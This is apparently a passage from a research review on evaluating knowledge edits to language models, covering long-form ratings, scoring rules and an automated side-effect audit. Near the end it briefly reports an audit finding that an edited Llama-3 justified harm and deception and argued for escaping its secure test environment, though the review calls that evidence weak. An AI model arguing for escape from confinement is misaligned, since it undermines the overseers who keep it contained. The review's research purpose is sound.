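Raters scored the articles on five qualities, using a scale from 1 to 7:

- edit consistency: whether the text treats the new fact as true;
- factual consistency: whether it agrees with facts that held before the edit, which is the counterpart of locality;
- internal consistency: whether the articles contradict themselves or each other;
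- topicality: whether they stay on the subject;
- naturalness: whether they read fluently.

The human study compared three sources of text for 12 CounterFact edits: the unedited Llama-2-7b-chat, the same model after a ROME edit, and people who wrote as if the edit were true. The unedited model scored higher than the ROME version on almost every measure except edit consistency and topicality. Separately, four of the researchers checked the articles against individual statements, such as the year of the tower's completion. The ROME models' articles supported fewer of the true statements than the unedited model's did.

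Some of these facts ought to change with the edit. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, so an article that says so is right to contradict the old fact. It is less clear where the Champ de Mars should be. But the human writers had to accept the edit too, and their articles were still more factually consistent than ROME's, so the necessary consequences of the edits don't account for all of ROME's loss. The sample is small, though, and the team replaced some of the first surveys because raters disagreed widely or gave every answer the middle score.

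To test more editors, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller language model to imitate the ratings and applied it to 300 edits. ROME and MEMIT again lost factual consistency, even though they often did best on the usual short tests. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, stayed close to the unedited model on factual consistency but was worse at making the edit.

They found little or no correlation between the long-form and short-form scores, and concluded that the long-form test measures something new. But noise in the automatic ratings would also weaken the correlation. Their comparison of the two formulas from the ROME paper with human ratings is firmer evidence, and it found generally poor agreement.

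The paired articles may reveal some of the damage that appears only when the edited subject is mentioned. An article about the Champ de Mars that has to name nearby landmarks will probably name the Eiffel Tower. The edit can then affect everything the model writes after that, even though the prompt never mentioned the tower. Ordinary neighbourhood prompts stop before the model has written anything, so they can't detect this damage. Nobody seems to have checked whether the errors in these articles cluster after such mentions.

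### Free answers to the same remote questions

Letting the model write its own answer doesn't help if the question is far from the edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* built a data set called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing collections and scored edits by using a second model to judge the answers. Averaged across the editors and models in the study, single edits on QAEdit succeeded 95.6% of the time by the usual method and 38.9% by this one.

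The locality results for single edits, in contrast, were "consistently favorable" and appear in an appendix. The paper's locality questions come from zsRE and are unrelated to the edits. For example, an edit about the husband of the photographer Grete Stern is paired with a question about when a clock tower in London was built. A ROME-style edit has almost no effect on the model's answer to such a question, however the answer is scored. According to the paper, the limited scope of locality tests "fails to capture the full extent of editing side effects".

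(WISE's low locality score on free answers came after 1,000 successive edits.)

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Some later data sets search the generated text for the expected answer. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared this rule with two older ones on the same edited models. They made edits in batches of 16 and tested 2,048 records from each data set. Besides MEMIT, they used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights, and two methods that put new facts in the prompt. The in-context editor inserts all the facts in the batch, while the retriever inserts only the four that look most relevant.

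The table gives their results for CounterFact on GPT-J, in per cent. Greedy match is the token accuracy normally used on zsRE. For the last column, the model wrote 20 tokens.

| Editor | Two-answer comparison | Greedy match | Expected string in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| Retriever | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| In-context | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
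| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors in the two-answer comparison, last by greedy match and third by generated text. (According to the paper's text, MEMIT is last on both greedy match and generated text, but in its table LoRA ranks below MEMIT on generated text.) MEMIT and LoRA keep the same positions relative to the other two editors on GPT-2 XL, so the result isn't specific to one model.

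These scores combine prompts where the new answer is right with neighbourhood prompts where the old one is, so they don't measure locality alone. In the ROME paper, the unedited GPT-J preferred the new answer on fewer than one in five edit and paraphrase prompts and the old answer on 83% of neighbourhood prompts. Its overall score of 61.4% here therefore suggests that neighbourhood prompts carry roughly two thirds of the weight. MEMIT could have lost its lead because it changed more of the neighbours' answers or because its new answers were less often the model's first choice, and the combined figures don't separate these explanations.

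### Finding the right string for the wrong reason

Searching for a string works well on short answers but badly on long ones. For the study's prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was "Rome". GPT-J wrote about his years in the Italian Parliament and then, in a new paragraph, gave Rome as his birthplace. The search counted this as a success because the text contained "Rome".

Pohl and colleagues judged 200 examples by hand. In most of them, the expected string first appeared in the second half of a 64-token text. The search for that string missed few correct answers once the model had written at least ten tokens, but false matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens. On MQuAKE, a data set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the retriever scored higher than the in-context editor on generated text mainly because it produced more false matches.

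In a locality test, a false match can either hide damage or indicate damage where there is none, depending on which answer the evaluator searches for. For example, after the edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, the model might write that another Paris museum "is in Rome, where its founder moved from Paris". A search for "Paris" would count this text as correct and miss the damage. A search for "Rome" would catch it, but would also flag the harmless sentence "The museum is in Paris and displays sculpture from ancient Rome".

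A language model that judges the text can avoid such mistakes if it is good enough. On the CounterFact examples, with answers of 24 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the human raters 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the string search. The smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed with them 64.7% of the time, so a weak judge can be much worse than a string search. Pohl and colleagues caution that the sample is small.

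### An audit that does not need expected answers

All these checks start from an answer or a quality that somebody chose in advance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, instead have a language model propose differences between the original and the changed model, and then test the proposals statistically. The audit works as follows:

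1. Group a large set of prompts by topic.
2. Have both models respond to the same prompts. The responses are up to 112 tokens long, with some randomness in the choice of words.
3. For each group, show a strong language model (GPT-5) 20 responses from each model and ask it to describe how their content differs, in at most 100 words.
4. Give the description to a second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, along with one response that the first model never saw. This judge doesn't know which model wrote the response, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the original model. The test uses new prompts as well as new responses.
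5. Repeat the blinded rating (200 times per description for the knowledge edits) and check whether the judge did better than chance.
6. Correct for the number of descriptions, and have GPT-5 summarise the ones that pass.

Step 5 measures success by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that the judge scores a random response from the original model higher than a random one from the changed model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

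Step 6 matters because testing 135 descriptions at the usual 5% level would validate six or seven by luck alone. The audit uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\,q$$

and accepts the first $i$ descriptions. With $q=0.05$, on average at most 5% of the accepted descriptions should be flukes. If 41 of 135 pass, for example, the weakest of them has a p-value of at most 0.015, which with 200 ratings takes an AUC of about 0.59.

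Pope and colleagues tested whether the method could find a known difference by secretly instructing one copy of a Gemini model to take on a trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They ran the test four times for each of 36 traits. In every run, at least one validated description identified the trait, even though the prompts were about other topics. These instructions change a model's text a good deal, so the test is weak evidence about whether the method can detect faint effects.

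### Ten ROME edits to Llama-3

Pope and colleagues then used ROME to make ten zsRE edits, one after another, to Llama-3-8B. They also audited a Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Both audits used three sets of prompts. Persona contains statements in 135 categories, from neuroticism to the desire for power, and the model answers whether it would say them. BOLD consists of the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, many of them about people. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

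The table gives averages over three runs of the audit. The AUC columns are for the validated descriptions of the ROME edits, tested on the group that produced them and on other groups.

| Prompts | Groups | Validated, ROME edits | AUC, same group | AUC, other groups | Validated, unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 | 0 |
| BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 | 10.0 |
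| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.7 |

Persona is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. By that measure, the ten edits changed the scores by an average of only about 0.015 per category. The change for neuroticism was −0.005, but the judge could distinguish the original model's responses from the edited model's with an AUC of 0.729. The original model tended to write about distress sympathetically and in the first person, while the edited model wrote clinically, using diagnoses and named rating scales.

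The edited model also turned many prompts into questionnaires, with numbered scales or answer keys. Pope and colleagues suggest that this came from the question format of the zsRE edits.

The strangest change was a drift towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. The edited model often completed a sentence about an actor by describing a political exile, a prisoner or the winner of a human-rights award. It also presented a baseball prize as a matter of political dissent. In one run, validated descriptions from 15 BOLD groups, 11 of the 15 TruthfulQA groups and four Persona groups supported this theme. A neighbourhood test that compares two fixed answers could not detect this drift.

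Pope and colleagues connect the drift to the content of the edits. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the theatre director Abel Seyler's home when he died. Another placed a man named Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, and a third changed the year in which the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service. No edit mentioned Belarus. The other edits concerned subjects such as two American universities and the date of an actress's death, and the summary lists no drift towards those. The match is suggestive, but it was noticed afterwards, and some link was likely among ten edits. A second set of edits about other places would show whether the drift follows the edits' content.

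### Had the model begun to break down?

The drift is hard to explain by the mechanism of a single ROME edit, which acts mainly at the edited subject's name, because few if any of these prompts can have included the names Seyler or Naseem. One possible explanation is more general damage to the model.

The appendix contains signs of collateral damage. According to the summary, which is based on descriptions from ten TruthfulQA groups and a few others, the edited model produced loops, contradictions and non sequiturs "far more often" than the original. The standard locality score after the edits, measured with one question per edit, was 80.3%, and only five of the ten questions had a perfect score. This was already a warning, but it didn't show what kind of text the model was now producing.

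The editing code may have contributed to Pope and colleagues' results. They cite the original version of ROME, which has inconsistent keys, and don't mention the correction used in the Mirage experiments. If they ran the uncorrected code, their results are weaker evidence about ROME as a method.

The edited model had not collapsed completely. If it had been producing gibberish, a judge could easily have told it from the original, but on Persona about 94 of the 135 groups gave no validated difference, and the AUC for the rest averaged only 0.626. The original model's text also contained loops and invented facts. Pope and colleagues report no perplexity for the edited model, which would have taken little compute and helped show how far the damage went.

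### How much depends on the judge

The number of validated differences depends heavily on the judge. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, Qwen validated 29.3 descriptions of the ROME edits, GPT-5-nano 16.7 and a small Gemini model 14.0. In another experiment on Persona alone, with new descriptions and the Gemini judge, only nine of 135 passed at the standard settings, compared with an average of 41 for Qwen. Qwen's Persona count also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.

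A low count from one judge does not refute a high count from another. A judge that can identify the models without being told which is which must be using some real difference, which a less perceptive judge may miss. The counts are therefore poor measures of how much damage an edit did, but the validated differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The judges also agreed quite well on which BOLD descriptions worked best, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between Qwen's results and those of the other two.

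The results for the unlearned model support this. Qwen validated none of the 135 Persona descriptions for that model, despite twice as many ratings per description, so the procedure does not always find differences. Auditing the original Llama-3 against itself would have been a cleaner control, but Pope and colleagues do not report doing so.

A description can pass the blinded test even if parts of it are false, because most descriptions bundle several claims and the judge may need only one to recognise the model. No test covers the final summary, which GPT-5 writes from the validated descriptions. These gaps matter most for the claim that the edited model was more willing to justify harm and deception. Some of the evidence for that claim is weak. One description says that the edited model treated confinement to a secure test environment as imprisonment and argued for escape more often. Its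 AUC was 0.584 in its own group and 0.492, no better than guessing, in others.

### One edited model and three sets of prompts

All three runs audited the same edited Llama-3, so the edits were made only once. The results therefore come from one editor, one model and one list of ten facts, and don't show how often ROME causes such changes or whether MEMIT or fine-tuning would do better.

Cost is an obstacle to a wider comparison. The audit costs about $0.10 per description in language model fees, or about $20 for all 200 groups, plus the computing time to generate tens of thousands of responses. This is affordable for one model that somebody plans to release, but auditing 2,000 separately edited models, on the scale of the usual single-edit experiments, would cost about $40,000 in fees.

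The prompts also limit what the audit can find. The unlearned model showed no validated differences on Persona but about ten on BOLD, where it more often left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that examining typical responses to a fixed set of prompts can miss rare failures. Their three sets were not designed around the ten edits, so the audit did not test for loud facts, the new answers that appear after a text names the edited subject. An auditor could test for these by adding a fourth set of prompts that each mention an edited subject, such as Abel Seyler, and then ask about a different person.
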